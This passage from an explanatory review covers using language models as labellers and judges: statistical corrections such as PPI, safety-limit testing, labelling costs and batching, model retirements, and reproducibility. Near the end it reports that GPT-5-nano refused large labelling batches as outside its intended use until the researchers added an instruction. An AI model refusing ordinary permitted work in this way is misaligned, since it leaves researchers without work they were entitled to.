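- An r² of at least 0.4 makes a judge worth using. At that level, human labels count for roughly 1.5 times their number. For yes-or-no labels this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.
- Below an r² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the judge adds too little to be worth the trouble.
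- Researchers should aim for at least 30 human labels in each group they compare. The software refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15.

These thresholds concern efficiency, and Arawjo recommends applying the correction no matter how high the agreement is. The gains can also be small in absolute terms. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per group, and an r² of 0.4, the judge scores are equivalent to only about 17 extra human labels.

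In one demonstration, six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average scores agreed well with those of human raters on 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). But trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. The PPI-corrected test also found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

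Arawjo then redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as using the human scores alone. The uncorrected analysis was wrong every time because its result does not depend on which essays people check.

The correction can fail in two ways even with a random sample. If researchers adjust the judge's prompt using the human-labelled items, the correction will be too small, so they should keep those items out of prompt development, as they would for a final accuracy score. If the judge happens to agree with people on every item in a small sample, PPI treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per group, one with an error in each direction, and disclosing the addition.

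According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for evaluators to report confidence intervals and mitigate the errors of LLM judges. The guidelines do not specify which methods to use with small samples.

### Corrections inside a regression

Social scientists usually want to know how a label relates to something else, such as whether hostility rises before elections. PPI can handle regressions, but *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method specifically for this setting, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with an adjusted value:

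adjusted value = predicted label + (R/π) × (human label − predicted label)

Here R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researchers would choose that text for human labelling. In the simplest version, the predicted label is the label the model gave.

If people label 200 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.02. A post that only the model has labelled keeps its label. If the model labels a post hostile (1) and a person disagrees (0), the adjusted value is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. This value makes no sense as a label for one post; it is so large because the post represents about 50 others like it that nobody checked. Averaging the adjusted values over the whole collection removes the model's bias, and the researcher can use them as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

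Researchers can give texts different chances of being selected for human labelling, as long as they know each text's chance and none is zero. For example, they could have people label a larger share of a small party's posts. The method fails if coders skip difficult texts or choose which texts to label, because the researchers then don't know each text's chance of selection.

In tests on 18 social science tasks, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* found that design-based supervised learning gave estimates with little bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method needs the full collection of texts at the start and does not cover texts that arrive later from a different source. It corrects only labels used as the outcome, so it would not help a researcher who uses hostility to predict something else. It does not improve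 the labels of individual texts. Arawjo chose PPI for evalstats partly because earlier work had found design-based supervised learning inconsistent, for unknown reasons.

### Safety limits and small samples

A safety team may only need to know whether a chatbot's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. They first calculate the failure rate that the judge's labels would give for a chatbot exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The chatbot passes only if its failure rate, based on the judge's labels, is below this threshold.

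If the limit on a chatbot's failure rate is 5%, a judge that flags 80% of failures and 5% of acceptable replies would flag 8.75% of replies from a chatbot at that limit. With 10,000 judge labels, and 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies for calibration, the margin is about 3.4 points, so a chatbot passes only if the judge flags less than 5.3% of its replies. The judge would flag 5% of replies even from a chatbot that never fails, so a chatbot would need a true failure rate of 0.4% or lower to have at least an even chance of passing.

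Labelling 200 random replies by hand would be a better test. The chatbot would pass if at most 4 replies failed, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time. When failures are rare, the judge's most important property is a low false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for their test to outperform human labels alone. They accept that PPI is often better at recognising safe models, but prefer their approach because it shows which of the judge's error rates is the problem.

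With few human labels, estimates of those error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, restricting each error rate to a plausible range based on the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Making the estimates separately for replies on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels.

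The drawback is that estimates are somewhat biased whenever a true error rate lies outside its range. Shen and colleagues use 75% ranges, so this should happen fairly often. Their method suits a team that wants its estimate to be close on average. It is less suitable for certifying that a chatbot is safe, because a guaranteed error rate matters more there.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

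Since n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − r²), a judge can save almost all human labelling only if its correlation with the human labels, r, is close to 1. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge labels there are. This limit applies in the case developers care about most, the evaluation of a new model that may be better than the judge.

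The theorem applies when both the true scores and the judge's verdicts are yes or no, the human labels come from a random sample, and the correction is unbiased. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores. The theorem does not cover methods that accept some bias, such as that of Shen and colleagues.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on those answers are right 90% of the time. The judge could reach that accuracy by approving every answer, but its verdicts wouldn't help identify the wrong ones. The most informative judge with the same accuracy would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. Even then, the squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the true labels is only 0.44, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge.

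The same arithmetic applies to labelling texts. If 90% of posts are harmless and a model labels 90% of all posts correctly, it is no more accurate than labelling every post harmless, and it cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a model as judge rarely saved more than half of the human labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit with recent models. Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. With the sensitivity and specificity correction, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than direct human checking, and no pair did on questions with images.

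The best result was a saving of about 31% of the human labels, when GPT-5.5 judged the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but the correction required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often.

That fourfold increase is due to the correction method as well as the judge. PPI++ would have given the judge's verdicts little weight and, with enough human labels, would have done no worse than direct checking. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the team could find the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration at no extra cost, so real savings would be smaller.

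They had more success using a model's stated confidence to decide which answers people should check. They divided GPT-5.5's answers into bands by confidence and sampled from each band in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This method can work even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. Taking equal numbers from each band instead raised the error to 4.6 points, because very few answers fell into the low-confidence bands.

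### Errors in the human labels

All these methods correct the model's labels towards the human ones, so they reproduce any bias in the human labels. Choi and colleagues describe this with the same formula as for a judge. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of unsafe replies but also mark 3% of safe replies as unsafe. If the true rate is 5%, they will report

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 7.6%

Even a perfect correction of the judge would then give the wrong figure of 7.6%, and a larger human sample would only make the team more confident in it.

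If the team knows the reviewers' error rates, it can apply the correction formula to the reviewers' labels too. It could estimate those rates by having experts settle the correct label for a smaller set of replies. If the team has only one label per reply and no information about the reviewers' reliability, it generally can't recover the true rate.

Correcting for errors by both the judge and the reviewers also requires assuming that their errors are unrelated among replies with the same true label. This will often be false. For example, both may mislabel a reply that gives dangerous advice in technical language, and such shared errors will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

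For some tasks it is unclear what counts as an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing a judge's preference for longer texts from its rankings helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to the correct answer. On a set of machine-written summaries, the same correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones, because the human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores (the correlation was 0.79). The scores alone don't show whether those raters valued the extra detail or had the same bias as the judge.

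Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the correct label or have a rule for settling disagreements. When texts support more than one reading, the ambiguity-aware bounds of Nakamura and colleagues reflect the uncertainty better. When the correct label is clear but reviewers sometimes make mistakes, having two or three people label each calibration item may be a better use of the budget than labelling more items once.

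## What labelling costs

A careful team pays people to label a sample for checking, whichever tool labels the texts. A prompted model costs little to set up but adds a charge for every text, while a trained classifier costs more to set up and very little to run. Which is cheaper depends largely on the number of texts.

### The break-even volume

A full budget has five parts:

- Human labels, for training or checking. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, put the price of labelling 1,000 tweets at $124 with three crowd workers per tweet, or $187 with one research assistant who earns $15 an hour and takes 45 seconds per tweet. Neither figure includes finding and training the coders.
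- Model calls. Providers charge by the token, and they charge for the instructions every time a researcher sends them.
- Hardware. An encoder needs a graphics processor for training, but it can then run on an ordinary server.
- Waiting time. At the median response times that Valdes Gonzalez measured, a million encyclopedia entries sent one after another would take GPT-4o 4.7 days and BERT 2.4 days. Sending many at once shortens both. A research assistant would need about 30 hours to label 2,440 tweets for training.
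- Staff time, for writing and testing prompts or for training and maintaining a classifier.

Leaving out staff time and the hardware for training, the trained classifier becomes cheaper above this number of texts:

volume = (extra human labels needed for training × price per label) / (prompted price per text − encoder price per text)

Labels for checking drop out, because both methods need them. Suppose the classifier takes 2,640 labels in all, the size of SORRY-Bench's training set, and the prompted model takes only 200, for checking. Training then requires 2,440 extra labels. At $0.09 each, roughly what crowd workers cost Gilardi and colleagues in 2023, they come to about $220. On Valdes Gonzalez's encyclopedia entries, GPT-4o cost $463.20 per million texts and BERT $10.77, so

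volume = (2,440 × $0.09) / ($0.00046320 − $0.00001077) ≈ 485,000 texts

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| Whole film reviews instead of encyclopedia entries | 270,000 |
| No change | 485,000 |
| Labels from a research assistant, at 19 cents each | 1.0 million |
| One extra day of staff time for training, at $300 | 1.1 million |
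| Short passages about films instead of encyclopedia entries | 1.2 million |
| Labels at $1 each | 5.4 million |
| 560,000 training labels, as many as BERT had in that test | 111 million |

A dollar per label is realistic for longer texts, since an assistant paid $15 an hour costs that much if each text takes four minutes. The last row matters because the example draws on more than one study. BERT trained on 2,440 labels would cost the same to run as the version Valdes Gonzalez tested, but it might be less accurate.

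Few academic projects have millions of texts. Labelling 20,000 encyclopedia entries with GPT-4o would cost about $9, so saving money is a poor reason to train a classifier at that scale. Higher accuracy may justify training one, but the formula doesn't include accuracy.

### When a trained judge already exists

Xie and colleagues have released the judge they trained for SORRY-Bench. A team that accepts the benchmark's definition of refusal needs no new training labels, so the numerator of the formula is zero. The judge then saves money from the first reply if running it costs less than calling a large model. The team should still check the judge on some of the replies it wants to classify.

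Judging can also cost far more per text than in the encyclopedia example. Xie and colleagues estimate that one pass over the benchmark's 440 requests with GPT-4o could cost $3, or about 0.7 cents per reply. They tested 56 chatbots on the plain requests and eight on 20 altered versions. At that price, the 216 passes would cost roughly $650. Even a team that had to buy the 2,440 labels at nine cents each would spend about $220, which it would recover after about 73 passes, not counting hardware.

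A ready-made judge with a different definition of refusal may be no bargain, because the team might have to train its own after all.

### Sending only the hard texts to a large model

A team can also split the work between two models. In *Best of Both Worlds*, a Walmart study posted in October 2026, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues compared RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 at sorting open-ended survey answers into 16 categories. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 with its best prompts. After 106 minutes of training, RoBERTa labelled 10,000 answers in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took about 6 hours when it received them one at a time. GPT-3.5 belongs to an earlier generation, so these gaps are weak evidence about current models, but the team's way of combining the two models is still useful.

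RoBERTa first labels every answer and gives a probability for its choice. If the probability is at least 0.5, the label stands; otherwise, GPT-3.5 labels the answer. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for every answer.

GPT-3.5 improved the result even though it was the weaker model overall. If every call cost about the same, GPT-3.5 labelled about 440 of the 10,000 texts. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the gain of 1.5 points means about 150 more correct labels, so GPT-3.5 must have been right on about 150 more of those 440 texts than RoBERTa was. The gain depends on how well the large model labels the texts that are hard for the small one, and its overall score is a poor guide to that.

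Routing only catches errors in labels where the encoder's confidence is below the threshold. If the texts change and the encoder starts mislabelling some of them with high confidence, the large model never receives those texts, so people should also check some labels above the threshold.

The 4.4% also leaves out the cost of the human labels. RoBERTa used 21,000 labelled answers for training and 9,000 for validation, and Mathur and colleagues put the cost of human annotation at about $11,000. GPT-3.5 labelled the 10,000 answers for $16 without any training labels. RoBERTa would have to label almost 7 million answers before it became cheaper than GPT-3.5.

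### Many texts in one prompt

Mathur and colleagues cut the cost of using GPT-3.5 by 70% by putting 20 answers in each prompt. With 50 per prompt, the cost fell a little further, but the model failed to return a label in 41.5% of cases.

Batching saves money because the instructions go out once per prompt instead of once per text. Suppose the instructions take 900 tokens and a tweet takes 50. Sent alone, each tweet uses 950 input tokens. In a batch of 25 it uses 900/25 + 50 = 86, a saving of 91%. For articles of 900 tokens, the same batch size saves only 48%.

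In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (April 2026), Pipal, Vogel and colleagues tested how batch size affects cost and accuracy. They gave eight models the tweets about content moderation from Gilardi and colleagues' study, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Batches of 100 cut token costs by over 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size, while the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points in batches of 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their replies no longer had a usable format.

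Researchers can also ask several questions about each text at once. With 25 tweets per prompt, asking up to 10 questions kept every model except GPT-5-nano within 2.2 points of its accuracy with a single question. Asking 25 lowered most models' accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points. When Pipal and colleagues padded a four-question prompt with background text to the length of the 25-question one, accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the number of questions caused the drop, not the length of the prompt. For 100,000 tweets and four questions, they estimate that batching tweets and combining questions would reduce the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

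The tweets were short and in English, and the models received them in only one shuffled order. A text's label may depend on the other texts in its batch. Several models identified topics more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets indicated the range of topics. The same effect could distort the labels if a batch contained only one party's posts and the model rated each post's hostility relative to the rest. Shuffling the texts before batching them reduces this risk.

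Batching makes training harder to justify on cost. If batching cut GPT-4o's price by 80% in the encyclopedia example, the break-even volume would rise from 485,000 to about 2.7 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because Valdes Gonzalez's instructions were short.

### Training a small classifier on model-made labels

For very large collections, even batched calls can be expensive. Pangakis and Wolken calculated that labelling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4, ten per prompt, would have cost $8,990 at the prices of the time. Labelling 1,000 tweets would have cost about $15. They therefore had GPT-4 label a sample and trained small encoders on its labels, as Ding and colleagues had done with GPT-3 and film reviews. These encoders can label the remaining texts at very low cost.

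The study tested this on 14 tasks from published social science and scored the results against 1,000 human labels per task. The table shows median scores.

| Labeller | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT trained on 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

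Training BERT on 1,000 GPT-4 labels worked much better than training it on 250 human labels, and almost as well as training it on 1,000 human labels. But BERT also learned GPT-4's tendency to mark too many texts as positive. Although the two models trained on 1,000 labels had similar F1 scores, they made quite different errors, so a study could reach different conclusions depending on which one it used.

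In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B labelled 11,451 tweets as relevant or irrelevant to security analysts. The API charges, including a comparison of three candidate models, came to less than $0.70. Four encoders trained on these labels reached about 98% of the F1 they achieved with 1,497 human labels. With equal numbers of labels, the encoders scored about 3 points higher when trained on human ones, so the larger number of LLM labels made up for some of their lower quality.

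Adding the 11,451 model labels to the human labels lowered F1 for three of the four encoders, so a team that already has good human labels may do better without the model labels. The test was fairly easy, because Kurniawan and colleagues had removed the 103 tweets on which their two annotators disagreed.

In the break-even example, GPT-4o could supply the 2,440 training labels for about $1.13, and the encoder would then pay for itself after 2,500 texts. The break-even point would then depend mainly on staff time, since one $300 day spent training the encoder would raise it back to about 670,000 texts.

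### Falling prices and the cost of checking

Model calls are getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old.

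The slower rate is the better guide for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If the encoder's price stayed the same, a 4.7-fold fall in the prompted model's price would raise the break-even volume in the example to about 2.5 million texts, and a 13-fold fall would raise it to 8.8 million. After a second year of 13-fold decline, the prompted model would cost less per text than BERT, so the encoder would never pay for itself.

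These projections are rough, because the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not text labelling. Rates also vary between benchmarks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another. The trend follows the cheapest model at any given time, so researchers get the full saving only if they keep switching models and check each new one against their human labels.

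The price of the human labels used to check a model depends on wages and reading time. Labelling 10,000 encyclopedia entries with GPT-4o would cost $4.63, while 200 human labels to check the results would cost $200 at $1 each. Checking would account for 98% of the combined cost, so cheaper model calls would save little.

The number of human labels needed depends on how closely the model's labels correlate with the human ones. Cheaper calls reduce that number only if they let the team afford a model that agrees better with people.

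*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) examines how to divide the work between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The benefit depended on how large the cheap rater's errors were, how unevenly they were spread across items, and how much the expensive rater's scores varied. If a model is reliable on plain statements but often mislabels sarcastic ones, a team can have people label a larger share of the posts that look sarcastic, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

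## Whether results can be reproduced

Researchers can save money by moving to each cheaper model as it comes out, but providers also force such moves by withdrawing old models. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, warned that others might be unable to replicate work done with ChatGPT six months later, and recommended training a classifier instead. How much a withdrawal matters depends on what a later researcher wants to do:

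- get the same labels again from the same texts, prompt and model;
- reach the same conclusion with a different model;
- audit the original labels, by reading some of the texts and checking whether the labels fit the codebook.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) use "replicability" for getting the same results again and "robustness" for reaching similar findings with another model. Once a provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer rerun it to get the same labels. They can still try another model or audit the old labels if someone kept the texts, prompts and labels.

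### The end of GPT-3.5-turbo

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo on October 23, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retirements, still gave that date in August. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns, so it appears to have shut the model down. The table gives the date for the last version of each model.

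| Model | Shutdown date | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | October 23, 2026 | SORRY-Bench's highest-scoring judge |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | October 23, 2026 | Törnberg's test on politicians' messages |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | December 11, 2026 | Pipal and colleagues' test of batching |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | Quan and colleagues' comparison of judges |

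The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been available for 29 months, but the first version of GPT-5 for only 16. Pipal and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and by mid-December nobody will be able to rerun the parts that used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for GPT-4o, which is often less time than peer review takes.

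When OpenAI retires a base model, classifiers fine-tuned from it also become unavailable, because customers can't download them. Training a replacement through OpenAI is now rarely possible. The company closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. SORRY-Bench remains usable because its team also released a judge built on Mistral 7B, which anyone can download and keep.

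Withdrawing a model doesn't make a finished study's labels wrong, but it causes a bigger problem for benchmarks, whose teams want to compare new chatbots with old ones. If the new judge is stricter than GPT-4o about what counts as compliance, new chatbots will seem to comply less often than old ones even if they comply equally often. A team can avoid this by keeping every chatbot's replies and having the new judge label them all. Until January 14, it can also run GPT-4o and its replacement on the same replies and report how often their labels differ. Without stored replies, the team would have to question the old chatbots again, and providers have withdrawn some of those too.

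### Names that move to a new model

The model behind a name can change well before the name is shut down. OpenAI used the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" for a series of snapshots, the last from January 2024. Gilardi and colleagues published their study in July 2023, so anyone who reran their prompts under the same name in 2026 got labels from a different model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI still silently updates the models behind names containing "latest", such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the name of a dated snapshot.

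In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. This is the best-known early evidence of drift, but both versions are long obsolete and the task has little to do with labelling text.

In a 2024 study summarised by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to change regression estimates and their statistical significance. The proprietary models varied more from run to run than crowd workers did. A Llama model installed on the researchers' own computers varied less.

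### Why one snapshot can give different labels

Even a fixed snapshot may not return the same label twice. The software draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's scores, z, and on a setting called temperature, T:

P(token k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a post a 60% chance of the label "hostile" and a 40% chance of "harmless". Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the chances become 88% and 12%, and two runs will disagree 21% of the time. For a clearer post, with chances of 99% and 1%, two runs will disagree only 2% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

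Randomness therefore mostly affects borderline texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that running a single model repeatedly can help identify ambiguous texts, though this works better in some cases than in others.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which should give the same label every time. In practice, the scores can vary slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101.

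A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the servers add numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two labels are almost tied, that difference can change which one scores higher. The risk is greater when a model writes out its reasoning first, since one changed word can alter everything after it, including the label.

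Some models can't be run at a temperature of zero. Pipal and colleagues could run GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano only at a temperature of 1, and couldn't turn off the hidden reasoning that both models produce before they answer. They ran the other six models in their test at zero.

The differences between runs are often small. Even in 2023, two runs of ChatGPT by Gilardi and colleagues gave different labels to only 3% to 9% of texts. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tests on political advertising, repeated runs of Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Runs with similar scores can still label individual texts differently, because labels that become wrong can offset others that become right. Researchers should also report the share of texts whose label changed.

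Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication should count as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. This standard is sensible for models that are random by design, but the original study has to include enough runs. Gemma's three scores give a range of only 0.511 to 0.515. If scores are normally distributed, a fourth run will fall outside a two-standard-deviation range estimated from three runs about 23% of the time, even though nothing has changed.

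### When another model gives another answer

Switching to a different model usually changes far more labels than rerunning the same one. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* found that models with similar accuracy gave very different estimates of how common a category was. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models used the same scoring guide to rate how exposed job tasks are to AI. Agreement was as low as 57%, and the average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. The estimated effect of AI on labour markets across US counties was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but not significant with another's.

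Repeating the analysis with a second model, as is usually advised, can expose a fragile result but can't confirm that a result is sound. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reanalysed tweets by US legislators. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. Ten combinations of prompted model and prompt all gave the opposite result, and eight of the ten differences were statistically significant. A researcher who checked one of these models against another would have found that they agreed on the direction of the difference, even though both contradicted the human labels.

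The models agreed because they made many of the same mistakes. On average, two prompted models were both wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The overlap was only 24% between a prompted model and RoBERTa, which was trained on human labels. RoBERTa's labels also showed nearly the same difference between parties as the human labels did. A trained encoder may therefore be a better check on a prompted model than another prompted model, though it can also reproduce the human coders' mistakes.

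Correcting the estimates with human labels brought all ten within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, so the conclusion no longer depended on the choice of model. But combining a single model's labels with the human labels gave a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. When people labelled 10% of the tweets, the corrected confidence intervals were between 0.30 and 0.46 wide, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 for the same human labels without any model.

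### When an older model is good enough

A study based on GPT-3.5-turbo may still be correct even though better models now exist. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) argue that labelling errors will rarely overturn a conclusion, and they explain when this holds.

Their argument is about labels that a study uses to explain something else. Suppose a team wants to know whether offensive posts get more shares. In truth they get 10 more on average, half of all posts are offensive, and an old model mislabels a random 20% of each kind. Of the posts that it labels offensive, 80% really are, compared with 20% of the posts that it labels inoffensive. The measured difference is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 shares. With R as the error rate, this simple case gives

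measured effect = true effect × (1 − 2R)

A better model that mislabels 5% of posts would give a difference of 9. The estimate would grow, but the conclusion that offensive posts get more shares would stay the same. If the team knows from a human-labelled sample that R is 20%, it can also recover the true difference of 10 without a new model, by dividing 6 by 0.6. Bisbee and Spirling recommend a more general correction that allows for different rates of false positives and false negatives, and for other variables in the regression.

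The model's errors must be unrelated to the outcome, the other variables and the true label. This condition would fail if the model labelled crude insults as offensive but missed sarcastic ones, and people shared the crude ones more. The posts labelled offensive would then be shared more than offensive posts in general, which could make the effect of offensiveness on sharing look too large.

Bisbee and Spirling tested 14 versions of OpenAI's models, including two of GPT-3.5-turbo, on Törnberg's task of guessing politicians' parties. Error rates varied little between versions. The correction worked well, but Bisbee and Spirling had simulated the outcome to be unrelated to the errors. On a second task, labelling offensive posts, three older models each got 20% to 23% of posts wrong. The models missed 34% to 42% of the offensive posts but wrongly flagged only 14% or 15% of the others. Bisbee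 and Spirling warn that the correction can fail or overshoot when errors are uneven in this way.

The legislators' tweets show how much the condition matters. The label was the outcome, and the models' errors varied with party, which was the comparison of interest. Better models might not have solved this, since some of the ten combinations used GPT-5.5.

For an old study, researchers in practice need to know whether the model's errors were related to the groups or variables being compared. They can find out without the retired model by having people label a random sample of the original texts. Bisbee and Spirling would also allow a leading language model to label the sample, but this is riskier because the check will miss any mistakes the two models share.

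### Human coding is not exactly repeatable either

Critics sometimes hold language models to a standard of reproducibility that human coders have never met. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later, and that a project using crowd workers can't hire the same workers again. Pipal and colleagues report that the two research assistants who labelled Gilardi and colleagues' tweets disagreed on 6% to 21% of them, depending on the task.

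Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also object that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared human labels from a single pool of workers with labels from several models. A fairer test would use several pools of coders, perhaps with newly recruited assistants each month. Nobody knows how stable human labels would be in that test.

### What to store and report

The most direct way to make labels repeatable is to use an open-weight model and keep a copy of its weights. The loss of quality may be small, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that recent open-weight models did about as well as proprietary ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the cost of renting suitable hardware at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. Using an open-weight model through a commercial service is less reliable, because the service may change the model version or stop offering the model. Fang and colleagues caution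 that settings and the computing environment can affect an open-weight model's output too.

Results from fine-tuned encoders are even easier to reproduce, because the same weights and software return essentially the same label every time. Results are harder to reproduce when an encoder is trained again. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that RoBERTa could score 0.81 when tested on one tenth of the data and 0.90 when tested on another. Publishing the trained weights lets others reproduce the labels, and repeating the training on different splits indicates how much the score depends on which texts are held back for testing.

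The table combines Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's reporting standards with Pipal and colleagues' advice to report batch size and the number of questions per prompt.

| What to store or report | What it allows later researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Texts, codebook, model labels and human labels | Audit the labels and estimate the error rates |
| Full prompt, with examples and output format, and a summary of other prompts tried | Run the task on another model and look for selective reporting |
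| Exact snapshot or weights, provider and date of access | Repeat the labelling while the model exists |
| Temperature, random seed, batch size, software and hardware | Trace the cause of differences |
| Raw replies from every run | Count changed labels and check how the labels were extracted |

The reported prompt should include any instructions added during the study. GPT-5-nano sometimes refused large batches as outside its intended use, so Pipal and colleagues had to add an instruction, and they published its exact wording with their other prompts and raw outputs. Researchers should also keep their own copies of their prompts. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but scheduled that feature for shutdown on November 30, 2026.

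Researchers could report how much the labels change when the prompt is reworded, as well as how much they vary between runs. To measure the effect of rewording, they could use inter-prompt reliability or the similar score that Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) propose in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*.

Sometimes researchers can't share the texts they classified. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues published their data and code, but Twitter's terms allowed them to share only the ID numbers of the tweets. If a user deletes a tweet, a later researcher can't check its label, whether a model or a person assigned it.
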